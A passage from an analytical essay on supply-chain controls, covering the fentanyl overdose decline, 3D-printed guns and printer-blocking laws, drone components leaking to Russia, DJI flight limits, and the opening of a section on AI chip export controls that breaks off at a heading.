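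Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, summarises evidence that the average purity of fentanyl powder seized by police fell from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to about 11 per cent at the end of 2024. If the price of a gram of powder stayed the same, the price per gram of the fentanyl in it more than doubled. The number of seizures also fell, by 37 per cent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024.

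Drug users also complained of shortages online. According to *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, the word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 discussions on a Reddit forum about fentanyl between January 2020 and June 2023. From July 2023 to October 2024 it appeared in 143 of 3,993, about 27 times the earlier rate.

Overdose deaths in Canada began to fall at about the same time as in the United States, even though the two countries' drug policies are quite different. Canadian traffickers mostly make their own fentanyl instead of buying it from Mexico, but they also use Chinese precursors. A shortage of Chinese chemicals would therefore explain the Canadian decline better than a crackdown on Mexican cartels would.

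The purity figures have since been heavily criticised. Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, compared them with deaths in four American regions. If purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the national purity figure doubled, from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent. The fentanyl death rate rose by 9 per cent in the West but fell by 15 per cent in the South, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 45 per cent in the Midwest.

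Purity and deaths did fall together after October 2023, but so did many other things. Dasgupta and colleagues found that overdose deaths were more closely correlated with inflation (0.63), an unlikely cause of overdoses, than with fentanyl purity in the *Science* paper (0.37). The DEA also told its laboratories to concentrate on large seizures in 2023 and 2024. Large seizures tend to be purer, so some of the rise and fall in measured purity may have come from the choice of samples.

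This is a strong argument against using the purity figures as proof of a shortage, but it is less convincing as an argument that there was no shortage. If the figures are a poor guide to what people were taking, they can't show that supply was normal either. The regional comparisons also cover only 15 and 12 months. The Reddit posts and the urine tests of people starting methadone treatment do not depend on police samples, and the urine tests also showed falling fentanyl concentrations. But in Toronto, opioid deaths peaked around the start of 2021, while fentanyl purity stayed high until early 2024, so a shortage cannot explain the first part of the decline in deaths there.

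There are several other possible causes. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, examine some of them. Reuter was also an author of the *Science* paper, so he has a stake in the answer, but the essay is fairly cautious:

- Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without a prescription in 2023. The share of patients who had received it before an ambulance arrived rose only from about 16 to 20 per cent, and ambulance crews were treating fewer overdoses overall.
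- The government made it easier for doctors to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for addiction. More doctors prescribed it, but the number of patients hardly changed.
- Dealers increasingly mixed fentanyl with xylazine, an animal sedative that can cause severe wounds. Some users responded by taking less or by smoking instead of injecting.
- So many users had died, and so few people had started, that fewer people may have been at risk. Nobody has a good count of fentanyl users, so this is hard to test.

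*Why have overdose deaths decreased?* puts more weight on the last explanation. Doctors have been prescribing fewer opioids for years, so fewer people become addicted, and a model published in 2022 had predicted that deaths would peak in 2023. Slow changes like these fit the gradual declines that some states had seen since 2021 or 2022, but they don't explain very well why the decline became so steep and widespread in mid-2023. A shortage probably contributed substantially to that, on top of the decline that had already begun in some places.

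The evidence that China caused the shortage is weaker. President Biden and President Xi agreed to cooperate on precursors in November 2023, several months after deaths started to fall. Humphreys suggests that China may have begun its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies the drug trade at the Brookings Institution, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Beijing would have wanted to publicise any such action, and relations between the two governments were still bad at the time.

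China did act later. Its embassy says the government shut down 286 companies and removed about 160,000 advertisements between October 2023 and August 2025. In 2025 the DEA reported that some Chinese suppliers had become wary of foreign customers and that many Mexican producers were struggling to get key precursors. Chinese enforcement could therefore have prolonged the shortage without having started it. But an employee of one Chinese chemical manufacturer told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company still sold controlled chemicals and that doing so was "not much trouble".

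If precursors were responsible, the shortage has already lasted longer than most of the methamphetamine shortages. Producers could still build up stocks, change their methods or buy from another country, such as India. Northwestern University reported that by mid-2025 overdose deaths were rising again in nineteen states, including California, Arizona and Washington, although the national total was still falling.

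## Gun parts, ammunition and 3D printers, 2013 to 2026

Gun laws, like drug laws, rely on controlling a few things that people have to buy, and 3D printers let people make some of those things themselves. A 3D printer builds objects from thin layers of material, usually plastic. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group run by the law student Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol that could be made almost entirely on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days.

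Within days, the State Department told Defense Distributed to take the files down. It relied on the same arms export rules that had once covered encryption code, on the grounds that foreigners can read a public website. The group complied, but other sites already had copies.

### Eleven years in court

Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let it publish its gun files, but several states persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the settlement a few days after the files went back up. The Commerce Department took over export controls on most civilian guns in 2020, and it still requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, say that millions of downloads followed the group's publications in 2012–2013 and 2018. They are the group's lawyers,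 but nobody could recall the files even if the true figure were much lower.

New Jersey targeted distribution instead. Its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed in July 2018, and that November the state made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state who lacked a manufacturer's licence. The group now screens its website's visitors, refusing people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

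Defense Distributed's challenge to New Jersey spent years moving between courts in Texas and New Jersey. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case. The court held that the First Amendment covers some computer code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use" (opinion attached to Flores, *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*, 2026). Defense Distributed had not explained what its files expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add the details. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the ruling as a new test and a new obstacle for the group.

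Blackman and Flores reply that the files are like blueprints, since they do nothing until somebody adds software, a machine, materials and judgement. They rely on a ruling from 2000 that treated encryption source code as speech. The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition, then filed its brief on 25 November after the court asked for a response. The justices have not decided whether to hear the case. A ruling could make it easier or harder to punish people for sharing the files, but the copies will stay in circulation either way.

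### Three kinds of printed gun

Most printed guns are only partly printed. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* (Dass, 2024) uses a classification from the weapons consultancy Armament Research Services that groups these guns by the source of the parts that contain the pressure of a shot, such as the barrel.

| Type | Source of the pressure-bearing parts | Controlled items the maker still needs |
|---|---|---|
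| Fully printed | Mostly the printer | Ammunition |
| Printed frame with factory parts | Gun manufacturers | Ammunition and, in many countries, the factory parts |
| Hybrid | Improvised from ordinary hardware | Ammunition |

Fully printed guns are the least reliable, and many survive only a few shots. Guns with factory parts work best because those parts take the most stress. Hybrids usually fall in between, and their quality depends heavily on who makes them. Dass warns that printing a gun takes time and skill and is not as easy as "Download-Print-Shoot".

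### From the frame to the barrel

American federal law generally treats the frame or receiver, the part that holds the others together, as the gun. Licensed dealers must check a buyer's background before selling one, and manufacturers must give it a serial number. Federal law requires neither for barrels and slides. An American who prints a frame can therefore buy the other parts with little scrutiny. The finished weapon is a "ghost gun", with no serial number for police to trace.

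Before 3D printing offered a way around the rule, companies sold kits containing a nearly finished frame, which they said was not yet a firearm. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) brought many kits under the ordinary rules in 2022, and the Supreme Court upheld the regulation 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The majority held that the law can cover some unfinished frames, and kits that a buyer can easily turn into a working gun. It did not decide how unfinished a part must be to fall outside the law.

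The ruling lets the government regulate companies that sell kits, but someone can print a frame at home without buying a kit. *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* notes that the justices did not consider whether a gun file is more like speech or a gun part. Tighter rules on kits could push some buyers towards printers, much as controls on one drug ingredient pushed producers towards another.

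Frames matter less in Europe, because EU law also controls barrels, slides and bolts. A European who prints a frame still has to get those parts illegally or improvise them. The best-known hybrid, the FGC-9, came out in 2020. Jacob Duygu designed it to get around European gun laws, and it uses no parts that those laws restrict. Dass puts the black-market price of a gun in Europe at about £5,000 and the cost of a printed one at a few hundred pounds at most.

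Smuggled guns are easy to find in many parts of the Middle East and North Africa, so Dass sees little reason for armed groups there to print them. Printed guns are most attractive where ordinary guns are hard to get. A country with strict gun laws can therefore have more hybrids than a country with loose laws and still have far fewer guns overall.

### Ammunition

All three types need ammunition. A printer can't produce a working cartridge, and few people have the skill to make reliable ones from scratch. Britain requires a certificate to buy most ammunition for rifles and pistols, and other European countries have similar rules. American federal law bans sales to certain people, such as convicted felons, but does not require a background check. California began checking ammunition buyers in 2019, and gun owners have been fighting the requirement in court.

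Ammunition is still a fairly weak chokepoint. Many companies make it, hunters and sport shooters use it in huge quantities, and it can last for decades in storage. An attacker may need only one box, which could come from a small theft or a friend's purchase. A gang or a rebel army needs regular supplies, so police or soldiers have more chances to interrupt the flow.

There is little evidence about how often a lack of ammunition has stopped anyone. Dass describes a 23-year-old in Italy who made an FGC-9 and also tried to make ammunition, which suggests that he had trouble buying it. But members of a Finnish far-right cell posted a photograph of a gun they had printed, surrounded by boxes of cartridges. The man who shot the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 made both his gun and his gunpowder, without using a design for 3D printing. Japan has very few shootings, so ammunition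 controls may deter many people even though a determined person can occasionally get past them.

### How common printed guns are

Lieb (2026) reports in *‘It’s not going to work’* that American police recovered and submitted to federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The Justice Department did not say how many came from printers, and kits probably account for many of them. Police ask the ATF to trace more than half a million guns a year, so privately made guns of every kind made up roughly one in twenty of those in 2023. Part of the increase may come from police learning to recognise and report them.

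The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) cites an increase of almost 1,000 per cent over five years in printed guns recovered at crime scenes in major cities. The figure comes from Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group. The committee does not give the number of guns, so the increase could be from 10 to about 110 or from 1,000 to about 11,000.

Police in Ontario, Canada, also saw a steep rise, submitting five privately made guns for tracing in 2020, 51 in 2021, 63 in 2022 and 213 in 2023. These numbers include guns that were not 3D-printed. Homemade guns were common in some places before cheap printers arrived. In New South Wales, Australia, they made up at least 10 per cent of the guns police seized in serious crime investigations in 2014.

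Dass used mainly news reports to collect 165 cases of printed guns or parts worldwide from 2013 to March 2024. About 60 per cent were ordinary crime and 15 per cent had links to terrorism. Police stopped the suspects before they fired the gun in 19 out of 20 far-right cases, and none of the weapons was fully printed.

A larger search for far-right cases covered January 2017 to June 2024, using daily checks of newspapers in six languages, along with court and police records. A case counted only if the suspect had a right-wing motive and clearly intended to use 3D printing for guns or accessories, although possessing the files could be enough. The search found 35 cases in 18 countries, including one in 2017 and 11 in 2023.

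Suspects had tried to make or obtain a printed gun in 23 of the 35 cases, and had only the files in the other 12. At least 15 of the 23 cases involved an FGC-9 or a variant. Nineteen of the 35 were part of a violent plot, and in 13 of those the only guns the suspects planned to use were printed. But in six of the 23 cases the suspects already had conventional guns, so strict gun laws cannot explain all the interest in printing. Some extremists liked the symbolism, and others wanted to sell the guns.

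Britain had nine of the 35 cases, more than any other country. Strict gun laws may have pushed British extremists towards printing, but three of the nine cases involved only files, which British prosecutors can treat as terrorist material. The two collections of cases overlap, and neither can include people who made a gun and were never caught. The collections therefore show that police stop most of the plots they discover, but not how many plots police miss.

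In the worst far-right attack in these records, Stephan Balliet killed two people in Halle, Germany, in 2019 after failing to get into a synagogue. Some of his homemade guns had printed parts, and Dass says a malfunction reduced casualties. American police say the gun that killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in New York in December 2024 was probably 3D-printed, so printed guns are already dangerous in criminals' hands, even without better designs.

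Insurgents in Myanmar have used printed guns on a larger scale. After the army seized power in 2021, new resistance groups with many volunteers but few weapons made FGC-9s and used them in ambushes. Rebels in earlier wars, such as those in Chechnya, used crude guns to capture better ones from soldiers. An unreliable gun can therefore be useful to a poorly armed group even if it doesn't last long.

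### Making the printer refuse

New York and California have now turned to controlling the printers themselves. Normally, a program called a slicer converts a design into thousands or millions of simple instructions, which the printer follows one at a time. Blocking software would compare each print job with a library of known gun parts and reject anything too similar.

The comparison could happen in the slicer or the printer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigned against the encryption export rules, doubts that the small computers inside many printers could do it. The printer would have to reconstruct a part's shape from its printing instructions, and EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) describes a simple rectangular part that needed 173,490 lines of them. Manufacturers could have an online service check each design, which would put people's private work at risk,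 or make their printers accept files only from an approved slicer.

New York's law, signed in May 2026, sets up an expert group to write standards. The requirement for blocking software would start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the group decides the technology is not yet feasible. Stevenson points out in *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* that the requirement may never start. The state also created penalties involving gun files. According to *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder*, Colorado dropped a similar proposal over free speech concerns.

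California's bill originally had fixed deadlines. The version that senators considered in June 2026 would have banned the sale, from December 2029, of printers without blocking technology, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Under the final law, which CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) summarises, the state can't issue rules until ASTM International, a private standards organisation, publishes a standard. State officials will start checking for one by July 2027 and will have two years to issue rules once it exists. If there is still no standard in July 2029, they can stop checking. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* describes the change as a retreat from ordering the state to invent its own standard.

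The case for blocking is strongest for teenagers and other people with little technical skill. In *Leading the Way*, Everytown, the bill's sponsor, cites an 18-year-old in San Jose who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in his bedroom. Existing bans mostly let police act after someone has started making a gun, while a printer that blocks the job could stop some people earlier. The June version of the bill explicitly barred the standards from requiring perfect detection. A company that sells shape-matching software told Lieb the technology was ready, though the company would profit from a requirement to use it.

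Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but told Lieb that "it's not going to work". A user can alter a design until the software no longer recognises it. Only one person has to do this, because others can then print the altered file. Many printers also run open-source firmware, the basic software that controls the machine, which owners can replace with a version that has no check. The speed limits in GPS receivers have the same weakness.

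False matches could make the software hard to live with. Let p be the share of print jobs that are gun parts, d the share of those that the software catches, and f the share of harmless jobs that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked jobs that really are gun parts is:

pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one job in 100,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 90 per cent of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else. It would then block about 1,100 harmless jobs for each gun part it caught. If it wrongly blocked only one harmless job in 10,000, it would still block about 11 for each gun part caught. These numbers are invented, but they show why a high detection rate alone is little guide to how often the software would block honest users.

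Even a person cannot always tell a gun part from a household object by its shape. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hanger could look like a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The objection is fair, but software that always allowed wall hooks would have missed real gun parts. Timothy Watson, a West Virginia man, sold more than 600 of these conversion parts disguised as wall hooks and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2021.

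Older machines are probably the biggest problem. Decker estimates that the number of printers worldwide has grown from 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Udinmwen (2026), in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, reports that California exempts existing printers. Californians could also buy a printer without blocking in another state. According to the 1995 study of supercomputer exports, tens of thousands of machines were impossible to track, even though they were much larger and more expensive than 3D printers. Blocking would also not cover computer-controlled milling machines, which can cut gun parts from metal.

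There may be constitutional problems too. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought the restrictions on printer sales were probably compatible with the right to bear arms, but it was less sure whether forcing manufacturers to install particular software was compelled speech. The National Rifle Association argues that making guns at home is an old American tradition and that only law-abiding people would follow the rules.

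### Scarcity or punishment

Gun controls make some parts hard to get and let police arrest people who have them, and it is difficult to tell which effect is greater. In the 12 far-right cases where suspects had only files, a shortage of parts could not have led to the arrests. Daniel John Harris, a British extremist, had found a gun too difficult to build and had made nothing resembling one, but police still ended his attempt and he went to prison.

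Myanmar offers a rough comparison. Its rebels had the same files as European extremists, and the hardware for a hybrid is ordinary enough to find in either place. The main difference is that the Myanmar government couldn't police the rebels' workshops. This suggests that the risk of arrest does more than any shortage of parts to keep hybrids rare in Europe. But the comparison can't show how much more, because rebels also have much stronger reasons to build guns and can capture ammunition from soldiers.

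Scarcity also helps with punishment, because people who have to buy parts leave a trail. Dass suggests treating purchases of barrels and slides without frames as a warning sign that the buyer may be making frames at home. Police can use that sign only if sellers keep records and report unusual orders, as chemical companies have to do with drug precursors. A person who improvises the parts from ordinary hardware leaves less of a trail, so detectives have to rely more on online activity and informants.

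A printer lock could likewise help prosecutors even if it is easy to remove, because removing it may be evidence of what the owner meant to make. The June version of California's bill would have made it a crime to disable the lock in order to manufacture guns, but the summary of the final law does not include that offence.

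## Drone components and flight limits, 2013 to 2026

A drone has more parts than a printed gun, but most of them are ordinary consumer goods. The main parts are motors, propellers, a battery, a radio and a flight controller, the circuit board that reads the sensors and adjusts the motors. Soldiers in Ukraine wear video goggles to steer small drones into targets several kilometres away. These drones often cost a few hundred dollars. The Iranian Shahed-136, a much larger propeller-driven aircraft, carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms and can reportedly fly itself to a target up to 2,000 kilometres away. Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2.

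### Rules for nuclear missiles

The main international rules on such weapons come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which also led to the speed limits in GPS receivers. Its founders set it up in 1987 to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver a nuclear warhead. Because nuclear warheads are heavy, the strictest rules, Category I, cover only missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these. Category II includes aircraft with the same range but a smaller payload, and each government has more freedom to allow their sale.

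A Shahed has almost seven times the range needed for Category I but only a tenth of the payload, so it falls into Category II. Small quadcopters don't have the range for either category.

The rules had an even bigger gap for parts. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, and the export control consultant David Hayes examined components from Shahed drones in *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025). Very few met the MTCR's threshold. American rules treat some of the electronics as low-technology consumer goods, which companies can export to most buyers without a licence. Even a complete drone may look civilian, because the explosive can be its only military part and the user may add it just before launch.

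Governments that wanted to limit who could build a drone could control only the parts, because they could not realistically control the software. Since 2009, hobbyists have shared ArduPilot, a free program that keeps an aircraft stable and flies it along a list of map positions. It runs on cheap circuit boards, and anyone can copy or change it. Ukrainian drones that attacked Russian bomber bases in June 2025 reportedly used it. Tollast (2025), in *Drones*, describes how Ukrainians also altered ExpressLRS, an open-source radio program, to use more frequencies and avoid jamming.

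The United States has since loosened its controls on most short-range drones. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) removed the licence requirement for exports to friendly countries of many drones that fly for less than an hour, because of their "broad foreign availability". The final version in August went further. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, civilian drones with an endurance under three hours and a range under 300 kilometres can now go to most countries without a licence. Drones with certain thermal cameras or navigation sensors still need one, so that an adversary can't buy a cheap drone just to remove the sensor.

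### Tracing parts in Ukraine

CAR's investigators photograph the remains of a weapon, record the markings on each part and ask its manufacturer who bought it. Between February 2022 and April 2025 they documented more than 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons and sent manufacturers over 1,500 requests. But they see only some of the wreckage, a brand name doesn't show which factory made a chip, and some chips are counterfeit.

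The table shows where the parts in a sample of 3,211 came from.

| Weapon | Foreign | Russian | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian drones | 67.7% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Russian missiles | 52.5% | 36.2% | 11.2% |

Among parts of known origin, about 90 per cent of those from drones were foreign, compared with 59 per cent of those from missiles. Shaheds and their Russian copies depended on imports even more. CAR identified the brands of more than 1,400 components from 20 of these drones, and all but 15 of those components were foreign.

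A third of the components in the Russian missiles and drones carried American brands. CAR found no evidence that the manufacturers had sold directly to Russia since the 2022 invasion, or that they knew where the parts would end up. Most of the leakage happened when distributors resold the parts, often through China or Hong Kong. One Russian maker of satellite navigation units stopped buying from Europe immediately after the invasion and bought much more from a company in China.

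Many of CAR's traces led to the same few large distributors. This suggests that investigators should focus on distributors, since a factory that sells millions of identical chips can't track each one.

Russia has also replaced some imports with its own parts. In one Kh-69 cruise missile from August 2024, Russian companies had made 29 per cent of the components dated 2021, but 90 per cent of those dated 2023 and 94 per cent of those dated 2024. The 2024 figure may exaggerate the change, because foreign parts pass through several resellers and few made that year would have arrived in time. Delay explains the 2023 figure less convincingly. But this was a single missile, and Russia makes expensive cruise missiles in much smaller numbers than Shaheds.

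Western governments responded with the Common High Priority List, which identifies 50 types of goods that Russia wants for weapons. It included more than 90 per cent of the components CAR checked. The list is a guide for companies and customs officers, and items that are not on it may still be illegal to sell to Russia.

Hayes doubts that adding more items to the MTCR would help, because hobby drone parts are too common to license one by one. He would instead require a licence for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the buyer will use it for a prohibited purpose. This would let prosecutors pursue careless sellers. Hayes acknowledges that it would not affect factories outside the participating countries. A company that sells ordinary chips to a wholesaler may also have no reason to be suspicious.

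### New parts and missing NXP chips

More recent wreckage shows that the leakage has continued. Drones that Russia fired in late March 2026 contained American parts made in late 2025, according to Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Just months from factory to attack* (2026).

In August 2026 Ukraine shot down a Geran-4, a faster, jet-powered model. It contained nearly 100 foreign components, 12 of which had markings that showed when they were made. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) dates seven of them to 2026, three to 2025 and two to 2024, so none of the 12 could have come from a pre-war stockpile.

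There is little evidence for Vlasiuk's claim that parts now reach Russia faster than before. CAR had already found a part only about three months old in a Shahed from April 2023. However, a Chinese company had made that part, so it didn't have to get around Western controls.

Vlasiuk also said that chips from the Dutch company NXP had disappeared from recently examined drones after NXP tightened its export controls. If he is right, manufacturers can do more about leakage than they often suggest. But Ukraine can examine only the drones it recovers, and Russia kept building drones, presumably with chips from other companies.

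*One European Chip Keeps Turning Up in Russian Drones* (Tang, 2026) describes the STM32, a small European processor that is common in flight controllers. Engineers who switch to another chip may have to rewrite the software and redesign the control system. By May 2026, a Ukrainian military database had 270 entries for parts from the STM32's maker, STMicroelectronics.

Tang used company filings to find a route by which STMicroelectronics chips could reach Russia. An authorised distributor's Hong Kong branch sells the chips to a Chinese company, which builds them into motor controllers. Another Chinese company buys the controllers, and its subsidiary has sold drone equipment to Russia. Tang does not show that any chip from the wreckage took this route, and a chip would be difficult to trace once it was inside another product.

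*Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) reports that Chinese parts made up 65 per cent of the foreign electronics in Geran-2s by May 2026. In the newer models, however, most of the foreign parts were American, with 76 of 98 in a Geran-4 and 81 of 115 in a Geran-5. Russian engineers can evidently use Chinese substitutes in an established design, but they still choose American electronics for new designs and can get them.

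### The Limbach engine

Iran got the Shahed's engine partly by smuggling and partly by copying. The engine is the L550E, a small piston engine from the German company Limbach. In *The Cat's Out of the Bag*, the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons, reconstructs how the engine reached Iran and Russia.

Iran probably obtained as many as 34 of the engines in 2005 and 2006 through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan. By March 2011, about five years later, an Iranian company called Mado was advertising a copy. But Iran did not display a drone like the Shahed until December 2014, and such drones then disappeared from public view until 2019. A shortage of engines may have been one reason, since an attack drone destroys its engine each time one is used, while a few engines can keep a small fleet of surveillance drones flying.

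A Germany-based businessman from Xiamen, China, bought Limbach in 2011, and a Limbach company opened in Xiamen the next year. In 2017 a Chinese company took over the German business outright. Limbach's staff could then share designs and production methods within the same group of companies without smuggling anything.

In the second half of 2023, a Russian arms company used intermediaries to buy L550E engines from the Xiamen company for another Shahed derivative, the Garpiya. The United States and the European Union sanctioned the Xiamen company in late 2024, but by then it presumably knew enough to keep making the engine.

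The evidence linking Limbach to Iran's production is circumstantial. A Hong Kong company run by the Chinese business partner of the Iranian company Mado paid more than $450,000 for engine castings and spark plug caps, but nobody has shown that Limbach supplied Mado. Mado may have copied the engine largely on its own.

The Wisconsin Project wants governments to review foreign takeovers of companies that make common dual-use goods. Such reviews are probably easier than checking every shipment. They might have stopped the 2017 takeover, but by then Mado had already been advertising its copy for six years.

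### How much the controls slowed Russia

Western governments restricted chip exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By mid-2023, a factory at Alabuga, east of Moscow, was mass-producing Geran-2 drones with foreign parts. Russia was therefore routinely bypassing the controls within about a year and a half, helped by Iran's long experience of evading sanctions.

Production has grown a lot since then. The Alabuga factory made at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones between January and August 2024, by one estimate that Hayes cites. In August 2026 Russia fired 530 jet-powered drones. *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones* (Rushton, 2026) reports the Ukrainian prime minister's claim that Russia could launch up to 6,500 in November, about 12 times as many. His claim is an estimate of capacity from a government that wants more help with air defence.

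Russia has expanded production despite the controls, but these volumes don't show how many drones it would have built with free access to Western parts, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate. Russia was building factories, getting Iranian help and spending heavily on the war, so production could have grown quickly even if the controls were causing serious problems.

The controls have probably not made each drone much more expensive. Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production* gives Vlasiuk's figure of $30,000 for an Iranian drone. If the restricted electronics in that drone normally cost $1,000 and smuggling tripled their price, the drone would cost $2,000 more, an increase of about 7 per cent. The electronics prices are invented, but the extra cost would have to be much larger to make the drones unaffordable. A missing part could still hold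 up production, even if it normally costs only a few dollars.

American officials suggested that Russia was so short of chips that it took them from dishwashers and refrigerators. CEPA repeats the story, but CAR says nobody has found direct evidence for it.

The change of supplier is much better documented. American intelligence officials estimated that about 90 per cent of Russia's imported microelectronics came from China by 2023. This makes Russia more dependent on China, which could matter if China ever wanted to enforce its own restrictions.

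### China's hold on motors, magnets and batteries

China supplies about 80 per cent of the world market for multirotor drones, including parts. It also produces about 90 per cent of the world's neodymium, which is used in the magnets of drone motors. Neodymium magnets are strong for their weight, so a light motor can lift more. A speed controller makes the magnets turn by switching electric current between coils of wire in the motor.

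The Chinese government has begun to use this position. In late 2024 it held back batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker. It has also restricted exports of germanium, which manufacturers use in thermal camera lenses. Tollast reports that it limits or closely checks magnet sales to Ukraine. Chinese companies sent $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia in the first half of 2024, 72 times as much as they sent to Ukraine.

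That comparison makes Ukraine's position look worse than it was, because Ukraine bought many drones through resellers. Its prime minister said in October 2023 that the country was buying 60 per cent of the output of DJI, the largest Chinese drone maker. But Ukraine had to compete with Russia for parts, and some component prices had reportedly tripled by early 2024. Fibre-optic cable lets a pilot control a drone without a radio signal that an enemy could jam, and Russian buyers outbid Ukrainians for it even after sellers had accepted the Ukrainian offers.

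Chinese restrictions have made Ukraine's supply more expensive and less reliable, but they haven't prevented mass production. Ukraine still assembled about 600,000 small attack drones in 2023 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. It may have been lucky that China didn't enforce the restrictions more strictly.

Other countries have started to make replacements, but Tollast's examples show that they can cost much more.

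| Part | Supply outside China | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Flight and speed controllers | Several manufacturers | At least $180 a pair, against $70 for a Chinese set |
| Motor magnets | Small but growing | About ten times the Chinese price, by one expert's estimate |
| Video transmission chips | Available to Taiwanese drone makers | Up to ten times the Chinese price |

Ukraine now assembles many of its own flight controllers, but they probably still include processors made in Chinese factories. It also makes a thermal camera with fairly low resolution. European manufacturers expected to produce 2,000 tonnes of rare earth magnets in 2025, with the first orders going to carmakers.

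Hobbyists can build a motor by hand, so the difficulty is mostly in making motors at scale. Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the challenge is making 10,000 identical motors at an acceptable price. In July 2025 the three leading American manufacturers could together make about 48,000 drones a year, roughly 1 per cent of what Ukraine planned to buy.

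In August 2026 China ordered stricter checks on exports of controlled drones and parts to the United States, according to MLex's *China orders stricter review of dual-use drone exports to US* (2026). Broader rules took effect on 18 November. UNITED24 Media's *China Restricts Drone Component Exports* says the rules cover jet engines with at least 400 newtons of thrust, other drone engines above 16 kilowatts, some radio modules, powerful electric motors and speed controllers. They do not cover several other Chinese parts found in Russian drones, including anti-jam antennas, navigation modules and the small motors that move control surfaces.

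The rules require a licence for sales but do not ban them (Vivdych 2026, *Licensed, not banned*), so Chinese officials can still approve engines for Russia. Russia also assembles some of its jet engines from Chinese parts, so a rule on complete engines may have little effect unless officials apply it to the parts as well. It is too early to tell whether production has slowed.

### DJI's flight limits

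DJI also restricted how people could fly its drones after buying them. In 2013 it began adding no-fly zones to its software. The drone found its position by satellite and compared it with a map of restricted areas, such as airports. Inside a restricted zone the motors would not start, and a drone approaching from outside would stop at the edge. The software also limited how high the drone could fly. Pilots with a good reason to enter a zone, such as firefighters, could ask DJI to unlock it.

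DJI could change its map of no-fly zones through software updates. It enlarged the zone around Washington in 2015 after a drone crashed on the White House lawn. In 2017 it blocked flights over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State fighters were dropping explosives from consumer drones.

By then a Russian company was selling modifications that removed the limits, so buyers could get around them without programming skill. Both armies in Ukraine later reprogrammed DJI drones to fly higher than the factory settings allowed and to hide from AeroScope, a DJI device that could locate a drone's pilot. In March 2022 users complained that a DJI update had stopped them from undoing automatic updates. Programmers kept finding ways around the restrictions, and by one account they modified DJI's software 40 times in two years.

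In January 2025 DJI stopped enforcing its no-fly zones in the United States. Its app now shows a warning based on official maps, which the pilot can dismiss before taking off. DJI had already made a similar change in much of Europe. The company said that American regulators did not require the limits and that pilots were responsible for obeying the law. By then, American rules required most drones to broadcast an identification signal, which could help police find a pilot who flew illegally.

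The announcement came four days after a drone damaged a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the decision and said there was substantial evidence that the automatic limits had improved aviation safety. He had helped to run the system, so he was not neutral, but his argument is plausible. The limits did little against soldiers or smugglers, who could install altered software, but they could stop a careless hobbyist from flying near an airport. A warning is less useful here because a careless pilot can dismiss it.

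## AI chip export controls: rules, smuggling and rented computing, 2022 to 2026

The foreign chips in a Russian attack drone are mostly cheap, ordinary parts that sell by the million. By contrast, an H100, the Nvidia chip that many developers used to train AI models in 2023 and 2024, sold for around $25,000, and training a leading model took thousands of them. In October 2022 the United States began trying to keep such chips from China. Very few companies can make them, so the control looked much more promising than one on drone parts.

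### From design to data centre

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, comes out of a supply chain with five main steps:

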